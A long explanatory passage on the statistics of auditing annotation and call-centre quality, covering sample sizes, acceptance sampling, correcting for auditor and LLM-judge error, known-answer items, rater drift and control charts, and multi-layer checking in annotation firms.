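These calculations assume that errors are independent, which Klie and colleagues acknowledge may not hold in annotation. An annotator who misunderstands an instruction will get many labels wrong in the same way. Suppose an auditor picks 10 annotators out of 1,000 and checks 30 labels from each. If labels by the same annotator are slightly alike in quality (a correlation of 0.1), those 300 labels give only about as much information as 77 independent ones. Checking three labels from each of 100 annotators would be better.

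### The whole centre and the single worker

The same audit can give a decent estimate of a call centre's error rate and a nearly useless one of each worker's. Suppose an auditor scores 270 calls a month, five for each of 54 workers. If the error rate is 10%, the margin of error for the whole group is about 3.6 percentage points after one month and about 2 after three.

The audit samples only five calls per worker each month. Suppose one worker makes errors on 10% of calls and another on 20%. The better worker will get the better score in only 49% of months, tie in 34%, and get the worse score in 17%. Even if all 54 workers had the same 10% error rate, about four of them would fail two or more of their five calls in any given month by chance, so a manager who disciplined them would be punishing them for bad luck.

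Nevertheless, centres usually check a handful of calls per worker. In COPC's survey, 58% of organisations checked each worker weekly and 30% monthly. In Call Centre Helper's *What’s the Best Sample Size for Quality Scoring?*, Garry Gormley, founder of FAB Solutions, recommends five or six calls per worker, without giving a period, and says he has seen centres check up to 20. One of his reasons is that workers may find it hard to reach a typical target of 80% with fewer than five calls, presumably because one bad call out of five still leaves 80%, while one out of four leaves 75%. This reason concerns the pass mark and has little bearing on how well five calls represent a worker.

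Checking 20 calls instead of five would add quite a lot of insight, although Gormley also doubts this. A worker with a 10% error rate has a 59% chance of a perfect score on five calls but only a 12% chance on 20. His point about cost is stronger. He mentions calls of 10 to 15 minutes, and at that length, listening to 20 from each of 54 workers would take about 225 hours a month, more than one auditor works.

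Since the centre can't review enough calls per worker, it does better to search all 270 calls for errors that many workers share. Jing describes a centre where each worker takes about 200 calls a week, and the computer already records the time and length of every call and who took it. He recommends using these records to decide which calls to listen to, for example by spreading the sample over the days of the week. Software that scores every call would remove the sampling problem, but it would still make scoring errors.

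### Acceptance sampling

Often a client only has to decide whether to accept a delivery and doesn't need to know its error rate. For this, Klie and colleagues propose acceptance sampling, which the US military first used to check equipment on delivery. An inspector checks a random sample from each batch of the supplier's work and rejects the whole batch if the sample contains too many errors.

A simple plan consists of two numbers, the sample size and the acceptance number, which is the largest number of errors the inspector will tolerate. Take the plan "check 80 labels and accept the batch if at most 2 are wrong". For any true error rate, one can calculate the chance that a batch passes by adding the chances of finding 0, 1 and 2 errors:

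$$P(\text{accept})=\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{80}{k}p^k(1-p)^{80-k}$$

The plan's operating curve plots this chance against the error rate. The table gives some points on the curve for batches much larger than the sample. The last column is the average error rate in the client's final data if staff recheck every label in rejected batches and correct all the errors.

| True error rate | Chance of acceptance | Errors left after rechecking rejected batches |
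|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 78% | 1.6% |
| 3% | 57% | 1.7% |
| 5% | 23% | 1.2% |
| 8% | 4% | 0.3% |

If the client considers 1% acceptable, the supplier runs a 5% risk of having a good batch rejected, which statisticians call the producer's risk. If the client considers 5% unacceptable, the client runs a 23% risk of accepting a bad batch, which is called the consumer's risk. Many clients would find a 23% risk too high. They can reduce it by lowering the acceptance number, which rejects more good batches, or by taking a larger sample, which costs more.

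The 95% in the table is the chance that a batch with 1% errors passes. Passing doesn't guarantee that a batch has only 1% errors. If every batch from a supplier has 5% errors, about a quarter will still pass, and those batches will have the same error rate as the rest.

Acceptance sampling suits labels better than phone calls because annotators can redo labels. The last column shows that, with rechecking, the average error rate in the final data never rises above about 1.7%, however many errors the supplier makes, because the plan catches nearly all of the very bad batches. This assumes perfect rechecking, and almost all of a poor supplier's work would need to be rechecked.

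Inspectors can save effort by checking items one at a time and stopping once the result is clear. Klie and colleagues simulated this on CoNLL 2003, a language data set in which about 6.4% of sentences contain a labelling error. They used a strict plan, meant to accept batches with 1% errors and reject those with 3%. A single fixed sample required 585 sentences, while checking one at a time took 92 on average and nearly always led to rejection. Estimating the error rate to within one percentage point would have taken at least 803 sentences. The saving was much smaller on a set of film reviews with 2% errors, because that rate lies between the two limits and a decision therefore took more checks.

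### When the auditor is wrong

The arithmetic so far assumes perfect auditors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items are wrong, and the auditor catches 70% of errors but fails 3% of good items. On average, the auditor will correctly fail 35 items and wrongly fail 28.5 of the 950 good ones. The reported error rate is then 6.35% instead of 5%, and 45% of the failures are the auditor's mistakes. When errors are rare, even an auditor who seldom fails good work can produce a large share of unfair failures.

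If the auditor's own error rates are known, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 recovers the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for AI models that grade other models' answers, and the algebra is the same for people. With $f$ for the share of items the auditor fails, $s$ for the share of real errors caught and $a$ for the share of good items wrongly failed, the true error rate $p$ is

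$$p=\frac{f-a}{s-a}$$

In the example, (0.0635 − 0.03) / (0.70 − 0.03) gives 0.05, the true rate of 5%. Without the correction, this auditor's reported rate is too high whenever the true rate is below about 9% and too low whenever it is above, so good suppliers look worse than they are and bad ones look better.

A centre can estimate $s$ and $a$ by having its auditors score items with a reference answer, as in attribute agreement analysis. But those estimates are uncertain too. Leaving out some small adjustments that Lee and colleagues make, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

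$$\pm\,\frac{1.96}{s-a}\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{n}+(1-p)^2\,\frac{a(1-a)}{m_0}+p^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}}$$

where $n$ is the number of items in the audit, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of good and bad reference items. Suppose the audit covers 1,000 items, and the centre has tested its auditor on 100 good and 100 bad ones. The margin is then about 5.3 points, on an estimate of 5%. Using 1,000 good reference items reduces it to 2.8 points, while adding bad ones makes almost no difference. Lee and colleagues likewise advise against automatically dividing the reference items equally. When errors are rare, a centre most needs to know how often its auditors fail good work, and the supply of good items is plentiful.

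The correction can also do harm. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the effect of using checker error rates from a different setting. On a set of biology questions, the gap between $s$ and $a$ for one AI judge was 0.38 when it graded one model's answers and 0.09 when it graded another's. The formula divides by that gap, so a small gap magnifies any mistake in the rates. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, the corrected figures ranked the worse model higher with high confidence.

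The same could easily happen with human auditors. A centre that tested its auditor on simple billing calls might find that the auditor wrongly fails only 1% of good calls. If the rate on ordinary calls is 3%, using the 1% rate in the formula turns the reported 6.35% into 7.8%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected figure. The reference items therefore need to resemble the work under audit.

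Auditor error may explain why three teams reported very different error rates for TACRED, a data set for training models to recognise relations between things named in a text. According to *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), the data set's creators inspected 300 labels and estimated that about 6.7% were wrong. A second team reported about 50%, from a smaller and biased sample. A third team then checked every label and found 23.9% wrong.

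If the true error rate was 23.9%, a random sample of 300 labels would almost never give an estimate as low as 6.7%. Unless the sample was unrepresentative, either the original checkers missed about seven in ten of the errors or the third team applied a stricter standard. A larger sample would have made the creators' estimate more precise without correcting it, although the review treats the discrepancy as a lesson about sample size.

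### The Community Alignment data set

Preference labels pose a further difficulty because an auditor often can't say that a choice was wrong. Community Alignment, a data set that Meta published, shows one way round this. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) report that 3,603 annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India made the data set's 233,319 comparisons. The data set was meant to record how people's preferences differ, so a check that pushed annotators towards one right answer would have defeated its purpose.

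Each annotator began with ten training conversations of several turns. At every turn they chose the best response and wrote why. Auditors from Meta and managers from the vendor then read a random sample of more than 1,000 conversations and rated the written reasons as high, medium or low quality. The annotators worked in "queues" of 500 people from the same country and language, and a queue could move on to the real work only if at least 85% of its reasons were rated medium or high.

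This is acceptance sampling applied to people in training, though Zhang and colleagues don't say how many conversations came from each queue. With 125, a queue with a true share of 80% adequate reasons would have had about a 7% chance of passing, and one with 90% about a 96% chance. With 25, the rule would have been much worse at telling two such queues apart.

The training also included attention tests, in which only one response was relevant to the prompt. Annotators who failed two were removed, and a queue had to pass 85% of its tests. The tests made up 9.4% of the training tasks, or slightly less than one per annotator. A queue of 500 people would have taken about 470 tests, enough to judge the queue reliably. But many annotators probably never saw a second test during training, so the two-failure rule can't have caught many careless people at that stage.

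During the main collection, annotators had to give reasons for 28% of their annotations, and auditors did a similar check. The team removed annotators who copied and pasted their answers or repeatedly gave poor reasons. Suspected use of AI to write the reasons also counted against them. Over the whole project, the team removed more than 350 people for failing several checks.

Rating annotators' written reasons is a sensible compromise because it lets an auditor object to inattention without objecting to taste. But it is an indirect measure, because a fluent writer may choose carelessly and make up a good reason afterwards, while someone with a sincere preference may explain it badly. Annotators may also have taken more care over the 28% of choices they had to explain than over the rest.

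The audit also affected who could take part. Annotators had to write their reasons in English so that the vendor could check them in every country, although 66% of the comparisons are in other languages. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the data may not represent regions or populations where people speak no English. They also suspect that the requirement made it harder to recruit people with less education outside English-speaking countries.

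### What published data sets leave out

Zhang and colleagues describe their checks in more detail than most. They give the thresholds but don't report what share of reasons passed or how often two auditors gave the same rating. A developer therefore knows that the data met a standard but can't tell by how much.

Most publications report less. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* examined 591 papers that introduced text data sets, about half of which involved human annotation. Of those, 52% reported some measure of agreement between annotators, but only 18% estimated an error rate. About a third mentioned no estimate of quality. The sample probably makes the field look better than it is, because it came from leading conferences and favoured popular data sets. But some teams may have made checks they didn't report.

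When a data set's creators estimated its error rate from a sample, the median sample was 200 items. The median of all the reported error rates was 6%. An estimate of 6% from 200 items is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 10%. None of the papers gave a statistical reason for its sample size, and many had picked a round number. The review recommends inspecting at least 500 items, or the whole data set if it is smaller.

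Papers can also report low error rates that cover only some kinds of error. For *AIMS.AU*, Bora, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) hired an annotation company to label Australian companies' statements about modern slavery. In the first phase, which covered 5,670 statements over several weeks, the researchers checked ten random statements each week and sent corrections to the annotators. This was useful feedback, but if one statement in ten had contained an error, a week's sample would still have had a 35% chance of containing none. Afterwards, they reported that less than 1.2% of the annotations were invalid. That figure covers only faulty formatting, mostly missing dates, so it leaves out cases where an annotator misread a statement but filled in the form properly.

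## Known-answer items and the tracking of drift

In a sampling audit, an auditor judges each item after a worker has finished it. With a known-answer item, somebody settles the answer beforehand and mixes the item in with ordinary work, so software can score the worker immediately. GAO's test calls to the Medicare help line worked in much the same way. Managers can also reuse the same items months later to measure drift, a change over time in how a person or group applies an unchanged standard.

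### Making and hiding the items

English exam boards use known-answer items on a very large scale. *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2016), a report for the exams regulator Ofqual, describes the procedure. Before marking starts, senior examiners pick some students' answers and give each a "definitive" mark. Software then mixes these answers into the other examiners' work at intervals they don't know, typically as about 5% of what they mark. Examiners whose marks are close enough to the definitive ones carry on. Those whose marks are too far off may get guidance or retraining, or have to stop marking. The report's data from four boards included about 11.8 million marks on such items.

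Crowdsourcing projects often use a higher share of known-answer items. *Swift Linked Data Miner* (2017), which had online workers check statements that software had generated, cites a recommendation of 10–20%. It describes an entry quiz made up entirely of known-answer items, followed by sets of questions that each contain one hidden known-answer item. If a worker gets the hidden item wrong, the project discards the whole set. The researchers included items whose correct answer was "no" so that nobody could pass by always answering "yes".

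Preference pairs are harder to turn into known-answer items because many have no certain answer. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, require that the answer be certain and that the item look like ordinary work. They select the pairs where an existing reward model is most confident about which response people prefer. On most of the six data sets they tried, the model's predictions matched the human label for more than 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most confident about. They suggest using a few tens of items, or up to a hundred, and letting experts remove doubtful ones.

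If one reference answer in 20 is wrong, an annotator who gets every pair right will still appear to fail 5% of them. The reward model may also be most confident for a bad reason, such as having learned to favour long answers. An annotator who always picks the longer response could then do well on the items where the model is most confident.

Liu and colleagues tested the second requirement with 90 annotators. Some hidden items were ordinary-looking pairs, and others contained an instruction such as "select the first option". In both cases, annotators who got every hidden item right were more accurate on the rest of the work than those who missed one. But the difference was larger for the ordinary-looking pairs, presumably because even a careless reader can spot an instruction.

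As with audited calls, a handful of known-answer items is too few to judge an annotator. Someone who reads 80% of pairs carefully and guesses on the rest will get about 90% of obvious pairs right. That person has a 35% chance of a perfect score on 10 items but only a 0.5% chance on 50.

### How known-answer items go wrong

The best-known problem with known-answer items is that workers learn to recognise them. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that workers flag these items when a small pool leads to repeats. Suppose an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week and 5% are known-answer items from a pool of 100. After ten weeks, the annotator will have seen each item about five times. If ordinary pairs never repeat, the annotator can tell that any repeated pair is a test. Checco, Bates and Demartini, in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing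 Quality Control*, also found that workers who share information can recognise a limited set of such items.

Managers therefore have to keep retiring old items and adding new ones, which is expensive if experts write them all. It is cheaper for experts to pick labels from finished work and confirm them. Repeating some ordinary items also helps, because annotators can then no longer assume that a familiar pair is a test.

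Items can also be too easy. Rhead and colleagues point out that if every examiner gives an answer the right mark, the student may have left it blank. Using too many difficult items, on the other hand, makes examiners look worse than they are on ordinary answers. Dropping the items that many people fail would raise the pass rate but weaken the monitoring. The pass rate on known-answer items is therefore a poor estimate of accuracy on all the work, and a manager who wants to know that accuracy still needs a random audit. The pass rate is an especially poor estimate for preference data, where comparisons with a certain answer are usually easy.

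The reference answer may also be wrong. Rhead and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when the mark that examiners most often give differs from the definitive one. Another sign would be that the best workers fail an item more often than the worst. Managers should check for both signs before they retrain anybody. A wrong reference answer is particularly harmful if workers get feedback based on it, because the careful ones may learn the mistake.

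### Repeated items

A repeated item needs no correct answer. As in attribute agreement analysis, the manager checks whether a worker gives it the same label twice, with enough time in between that the worker is unlikely to remember it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare this with having an expert label the same pairs. In their model, an annotator judges a share $c$ of pairs carefully and tosses a coin for the rest. If a careful annotator changes their mind with probability $m$, the chance that the two labels match is

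$$P(\text{match}) = c(1-m)+\frac{1-c}{2}$$

The table applies their model to two annotators, one who is always careful and one who is careful on 80% of pairs. In the first two rows, the percentage in brackets is the chance that the expert chooses the more popular response, which is the same for an annotator who is being careful. The last row assumes that a careful annotator changes their mind 5% of the time.

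| Comparison | Always careful | Careful on 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the expert on clear pairs (95%) | 90.5% | 82.4% |
| Matches the expert on close pairs (60%) | 52.0% | 51.6% |
| Matches own earlier label | 95.0% | 86.0% |

An expert can hardly tell the two annotators apart on close pairs. Liu and colleagues estimate that on three real preference data sets with many close pairs, an expert would have to check 100 to 500 of each annotator's labels to judge that annotator reliably. They add that a company that could pay for that much expert time could have the experts do the labelling instead.

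The model probably overstates how useful repeated items are, because it assumes that careful people change their minds equally often on clear and close pairs. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical device in research papers, two annotators labelled examples partly by whether they found them annoying. On 80 hidden repeats, one annotator gave the same label 61 times and the other 67 times. The changed labels don't necessarily show carelessness, since an inconsistent annotator may have no preference.

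People may also change their answers because they have learned something. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) had people label techniques of social influence in the same texts before and after the main work. Their agreement with their own earlier labels averaged only 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, but the paper points out that perfect self-agreement would leave no room for improvement. Annotators with relevant expertise were more consistent with themselves, at 0.51, and their agreement with one another rose slightly, from 0.38 to 0.41, while agreement among non-experts did not rise.

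High consistency can be misleading too. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) compared the grammatical labels one annotator gave, weeks or months apart, to naturally recurring phrases in medieval Latin documents. At least 99% matched on each of three measures, which the paper calls an upper bound because set phrases are the easiest to label consistently. An annotator who always picks the longer response would also be perfectly consistent. Swapping the order of the two responses when a pair is repeated catches people who always click on the left, but not those who always choose the longer response. To catch them, a manager needs known-answer items in which the shorter response is clearly better.

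For labels from ordinary users, where neither method is possible, Cai and Li suggest pairing responses from a stronger and a weaker model and measuring how often each user picks the stronger model's response. If attentive users pick it 70% of the time and users who click at random pick it 50% of the time, it takes roughly 65 choices from a user to tell which kind they are, with about a 5% risk of error either way. But a user who prefers the weaker model's style would count as careless.

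### Four causes of a changing score

If a team flagged 5% of responses as harmful in spring and 8% in autumn, its members may have become stricter, new people may have joined, the responses may have become worse, or the instructions may have changed. To find out which, the manager has to vary one of these and keep the others fixed.

| Possible cause | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| The person drifts | The same people relabel their own old items under the old instructions |
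| The workforce changes | New and long-serving workers label the same items in the same week |
| The items change | Current workers label old and new items, mixed together |
| The standard changes | Current workers label similar items under the old or the new instructions, assigned at random |

The best first step is to check whether the items have changed, by mixing a random sample of spring responses into the autumn work. If the team flags 5% of them, as it did in spring, the newer responses probably contain more harm. If it flags 8%, the people or the instructions have changed, and the other comparisons can show which. More than one cause may be at work, so 6 or 7% would not be surprising.

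When testing organisations reuse a question in a later year, they can check for drift by having current raters score a selection of old answers alongside the new ones. This is called trend scoring. However, *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025), a study from the US testing organisation ETS, shows that the choice of old answers can create apparent drift or hide real drift.

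Suppose half of all answers deserve to pass, and raters judge 90% of answers correctly in both the first year and the second, so their standards haven't drifted. In the second year, the manager picks 100 answers from the first year to be rated again, 90 that passed and 10 that failed. Some of the original ratings were wrong, and raters still make mistakes, so they will pass only about 82% of the old passes and 18% of the old fails. The number of passes therefore falls from 90 to about 76, and the raters seem to have become much stricter. With 50 old passes and 50 old fails, the errors cancel out and the number of passes stays at about 50.

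The remedy is to compare current raters with a second rater from the first year, if one also scored some of the answers. That second rater will have passed about 82% of the answers the first rater passed. Current raters also pass 82% of them, so there is no drift. In simulations, Donoghue and Sgammato found that this kind of comparison worked and the usual one did not. An annotation team that relabels only its old "harmful" items would run into the same problem.

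### A control chart

A manager who tracks scores every week also has to distinguish drift from bad luck. Factories have used control charts for this since the 1920s. Suppose a team labels 100 known-answer items a week and normally disagrees with the reference on 10%. The chart's limits are three standard deviations either side of that rate:

$$0.10 \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{0.10\times 0.90}{100}} = 0.10 \pm 0.09$$

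The manager investigates any week below 1% or above 19%. If nothing has changed, this happens by chance only about once in 500 weeks.

If the true rate rises to 15%, the chance of 20 or more disagreements in a given week is only 10.7%, so the rise will usually go unnoticed for at least six weeks. The average wait for an alarm is 9.4 weeks, and there is a 10% chance of waiting more than 20 weeks. If known-answer items are 5% of the work, the team will produce about 19,000 labels during the average wait.

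A cumulative-sum chart finds small shifts sooner because it adds up the evidence from several weeks. With $x_t$ for the number of disagreements in week $t$, the running total is

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - 13)$$

13 is roughly halfway between the usual 10 disagreements and the 15 that the manager wants to detect. While disagreements stay at their usual level, the total keeps falling back to zero. If they rise to 15 a week, the total grows by about two a week on average, and the manager investigates when it reaches 9. If the team disagrees on 15, 17, 12 and 18 items in successive weeks, the totals are 2, 6, 5 and 10. The manager therefore investigates in the fourth week, although every weekly count was within the limits of the ordinary chart.

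This version takes 4.9 weeks on average to detect the rise, about half as long as the ordinary chart takes. It also gives fewer false alarms, about one every 680 weeks. The ordinary chart is still useful for large shifts, since it would detect a jump to 25% in the first week about nine times out of ten. A manager can easily run both on the same data.

Neither chart is much use for tracking individual workers. With five known-answer items a week, the upper limit on one person's error rate is about 50%, so they would have to get three of the five wrong to exceed it. The items also need to be equally difficult from week to week, which the manager can roughly ensure by drawing them at random from one pool.

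### Measured drift in human raters

The largest data sets come from exams, and they show little drift. Rhead and colleagues report that physics examiners gave exactly the definitive mark 94.7% of the time in 2013, 93.9% in 2014 and 94.7% in 2015. Ofqual's follow-up, *Marking consistency metrics an update*, also found that consistency was fairly stable between 2013 and 2017. But these figures compare examiners with the senior examiners of the same year, so the agreement would have looked the same if both groups had become stricter together.

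Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* comes closer to measuring a change in strictness. Mathematics scoring was stable across test administrations. Scorers became slightly stricter on short English answers, and on essays they became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. Together, these shifts changed students' results by less than one point on scales with a range of 432 to 582 points. Measurement Inc. scores tests commercially and has an interest in that conclusion, but the effect would have to be many times larger to matter much to a student.

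Drift can also make raters more alike. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated each rater's severity in five successive periods of marking an essay in a Californian exam. The raters drifted towards the average severity, perhaps encouraged by the feedback they were getting through their team leaders. A manager who looked only at agreement would have seen this as an improvement, whether or not the average was right.

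Clinical researchers often plan for drift. In the protocol for *Multisite randomised controlled trial of trauma-focused cognitive behaviour therapy for psychosis*, staff who assess patients must reach more than 80% agreement with the trial coordinators, and they repeat the exercise every four to six months. But *Audio-digital recordings for surveillance in clinical trials of major depressive disorder* cites an analysis of 63 papers, few of which reported how reliable the ratings were during the study.

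One useful exception is *Training and Maintaining System-Wide Reliability in Outcome Management*, which followed 315 practitioners who rate how well children and adolescents function. Their average correlation with the reference scores for behaviour was 0.95 after training, 0.89 a year later and 0.95 after three years. On most of the other scales, the correlation changed less. The three-year figures cover only 193 of the practitioners, so the recovery may partly reflect who stayed. Correlation is also a weak test of drift, because a rater who started scoring every child ten points higher would have the same correlation as before.

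Annotation studies are much smaller but report larger changes. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, one annotator labelled two batches on different days and found 5.6% of the examples from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. The items came in random order, so a difference between them probably doesn't explain the change. It doesn't look like gradual fatigue either, because the rate was flat within each batch. The annotator seems to have used a different threshold for the second batch, and a chart of weekly averages could easily miss a change like that.

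*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) looked at how far apart in time different annotators labelled the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all the labels came within a minute and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. The difference may not be due to drift, because the long gaps were mostly in later batches, when the annotators were under academic pressure. The near-perfect agreement on tweets labelled within the same minute is also a little suspicious, since people working side by side may have talked.

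### The rater-state hypothesis

A change that affects many annotators at once would be more serious for preference data than one person's drift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that shared working conditions could cause such a change. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a model on people's preferences.) Their claim is a hypothesis; the paper sets out a plan for an audit, but nobody has yet measured the effect.

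Annotators under prolonged strain may come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation over those that soon turn to practical help. The strain could come from distressing prompts in the comparison work or from other work, such as labelling harmful content. Since a few vendors employ many annotators on similar terms, a large group could shift in the same direction. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, with little direct evidence about people who compare responses. Public sources don't show how many of them also do that work.

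A small shift would matter. If 20% of labels came from annotators under strain, and strain made them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting response, that response's share of all choices would rise from 50% to 53%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove this bias, and the reward model could learn it.

Agreement checks miss any habit that a whole team shares, and a shared shift can even raise agreement. If 80% of annotators prefer the comforting response to some prompt and a shared shift raises this to 90%, the chance that two of them agree rises from 68% to 82%, so the data would look better. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that testing the reward model on labels held back from training would not help either if the same annotators made them.

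The other checks have similar gaps. Repeated items don't reveal the effect of strain if the annotator was under the same strain both times. Known-answer items can miss drift because their answers are so obvious. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a change in scores that moves the chance of choosing one response from 50% to 53% moves a 98% chance by only about 0.2 percentage points. A more promising test is to save a set of close pairs, some about distress and some neutral, and have both current and newly hired annotators relabel them later. But a developer would need more than 4,000 independent labels from each period to detect a change from 50% to 53% reliably, and more if annotators at the same vendor judge alike.

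The audit plan includes some predictions that could fail. Annotators should prefer validating responses more as their total exposure to distressing content rises. Only developers and vendors have the records to test this. The pattern should be strongest for prompts about trauma or loneliness and weak for factual questions. If labels stay stable over time, after allowing for changes in topic, model version and instructions, that would be evidence against the hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also plan a pilot with 200 prompts and three training stages of one publicly available model to test whether their measures of emotional style are reliable. They acknowledge that the pilot can't show what caused any difference it finds.

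### When the rater is a model

AI models that label data or score calls don't get tired, but their judgements can change overnight if the supplier updates them or somebody rewrites the prompt. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, found that apparently minor choices, such as how the prompt was worded or which model was used, moved results by 12 to 85 percentage points on typical business-research tasks. They recommend treating the model as an unstable measuring instrument.

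The practical safeguard is to rerun a fixed audit set after every change of model or prompt. This is trend scoring with a machine, and Donoghue and Sgammato note that the same problems arise when a testing organisation replaces a scoring program with an improved version. The audit set should be a random sample of past work, because picking items by the old model's scores would make the new one seem to have drifted. It should also include extra close calls, which the operator reports separately.

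The operator should compare the two versions item by item. Suppose each matches the reference on 450 of 500 yes-or-no items, an accuracy of 90%. If the new version corrects 30 old errors and makes 30 new ones, 12% of the labels have changed. If the new errors are mostly about one topic, labels on that topic will shift even though overall accuracy is the same. Running the old version twice on the same items shows how much of the difference is random variation.

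A fixed set has the same weakness as a small pool of known-answer items, since a new model may have seen the items in training. Keeping the set private and replacing part of it at each update reduces that risk. The old and new models should both label the replacement items, or the operator can't tell a change in the model from a change in the items.

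## Second checks by people and by models

Sampling audits and known-answer items mostly measure the quality of finished work. Annotation firms also try to remove errors by having a second and sometimes a third person check the labels before delivery. Software can now do some of this checking, both in annotation and in contact centres.

### Three layers in an annotation firm

Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022), in *Whose AI Dream?*, interviewed 25 annotators in India, most of whom labelled images for the car industry. They also interviewed ten people who manage annotation projects and twelve whose work depends on the data. The firms they describe check work in three layers. Auditors, one for every four or five annotators, check every attribute in every file. A senior auditor then rechecks a random sample, and the project manager checks the work again before delivery. By that point accuracy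 is usually around 98%, and some annotators said their companies wanted no errors at all.

This is far more checking than in a typical contact centre, where one auditor has 54 workers, but each check is quick. One annotator had a target of 65 images a day and put the auditor's target at 250. In an eight-hour day, that gives the auditor less than two minutes per image and the annotator more than seven. Scripts can find missing boxes and attributes, which leaves auditors more time for errors that scripts can't detect. For example, one annotation tool sometimes moved boxes out of place before it crashed, and an auditor who knew about the crashes could look for misplaced boxes.

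Wang and colleagues report the 98% figure from interviews and don't say whether it refers to attributes or whole images. If 98% of attributes are right and each image has 20 of them, only about two-thirds of the images are entirely right. The figure also presumably comes from the firm's own checks, so an error that every layer missed would count as correct.

Those checks compare the work with the instructions, which may not match what the client wants. In one case, a client rejected annotators' labels for roadside grass because the annotators had not separated dry grass from gravel. The instructions had not mentioned this distinction, so an internal audit could easily have given the work a high score.

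The layers also contribute unequally. Suppose annotators get 5% of labels wrong, and the first auditor finds and fixes 60% of those errors, raising accuracy from 95% to 98%. If the senior auditor then rechecks a tenth of the work and fixes 60% of the remaining errors there, accuracy rises only to 98.1%. A senior auditor who samples the work is therefore useful mainly for measuring its quality and deciding whether to send a batch back.

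### An experiment at four companies

Clients normally see only the checked labels, so they can't tell how much the checking improved them. Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Assured*, avoided this problem by working with a software company that handled the labels both before and after the check. To the annotation companies, the work looked like an ordinary project.

In total, 924 annotators outlined surgical instruments in frames from videos of keyhole operations, producing 57,648 segmented images. Four annotation companies supplied 216 of the annotators and all 34 auditors, and the other 708 were crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The auditors checked every image from their company and redrew whatever they thought was wrong.

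Separate groups of annotators worked from three sets of instructions. The shortest had 168 words on seven slides. The second had 446 words and included counterexamples and some rare cases. The third had 961 words and added pictures.

Rädsch and colleagues measured quality mainly by how much each outline overlapped with a reference outline. The score is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, so 1 is a perfect match. With either of the longer sets of instructions, checking left the median score unchanged at two companies and raised it by less than 2% at the other two. With the shortest instructions, checking did not help substantially at any of the four.

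The median is not very sensitive here, because most outlines were nearly perfect to begin with. On a related score for how well the edges matched, the median was at least 0.97 at every company, before and after checking. Most of the change was among the worst images. With the second set of instructions, the cutoff edge score for the worst quarter of images rose from 0.66 to 0.92 at company 2 and from 0.50 to 0.67 at company 3. But with the shortest instructions, company 2's cutoff fell from 0.61 to 0.49, so its auditors seem to have made some poor work worse.

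Severe errors, where an annotator missed an instrument or marked something that wasn't one, are easier to interpret. The table shows the share of images with these errors before and after the auditors' edits.

| Company | Short text | Longer text | Longer text with pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% → 17% | 20% → 20% | 10% → 10% |
| 2 | 22% → 28% | 19% → 13% | 14% → 11% |
| 3 | 21% → 19% | 25% → 17% | 16% → 12% |
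| 4 | 18% → 17% | 12% → 12% | 9% → 9% |

With the short text, the four companies averaged about 20% both before and after checking. Instructions with pictures lowered the average to about 12% without any checking. The longer text alone made little difference (19%), so the pictures may explain the drop, although the version with pictures also had twice as many words.

The amount of editing was a poor guide to its value. Company 1's auditors changed about one image in three and company 4's changed about one in ten, but the changes had almost no effect on severe errors at either company. A manager who judged auditors by how much they changed would have thought company 1's team much more useful than company 4's.

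Checking did help on certain hard images. In a further round, each company annotated 4,050 frames twice, using the instructions with pictures. The auditors were more likely to improve an image's annotation if instruments crossed, were partly hidden, were too dark or had smoke over them. Blood and reflections did not raise the odds. Rädsch and colleagues advise clients to improve their instructions first and then concentrate checking on the kinds of image it helps.

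The experiment covers one task in one medical field, where almost every pixel has a right answer. The auditors edited existing outlines, so the result may not apply to auditors who judge an item without seeing the first answer. The annotators also knew that somebody would check their work, which may have made them more careful, and comparing labels before and after the check can't measure that benefit. About 20% of the images from Mechanical Turk, which had no such auditors, were spam, while the companies produced no spam and cost less per image. But employment and supervision could explain the difference in spam just as well.

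### Why extra checks catch less than expected

In theory, extra checks should be very effective. If three auditors each independently catch 60% of errors, only 6.4% (0.4³) get past all of them.

A catch rate of 60% is realistic even for trained professionals. *Opioid Room of Horrors* describes a simulation in which hospital staff prepared a painkiller amid planted errors. Among them, 55% noticed a documented allergy, 55% an incorrect drug, 60% a wristband that didn't match the patient's record, and 63% an expired drug.

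Independence is much harder to achieve. The table shows the share of errors that remain after one, two and three checks under different assumptions.

| Assumption | One check | Two | Three |
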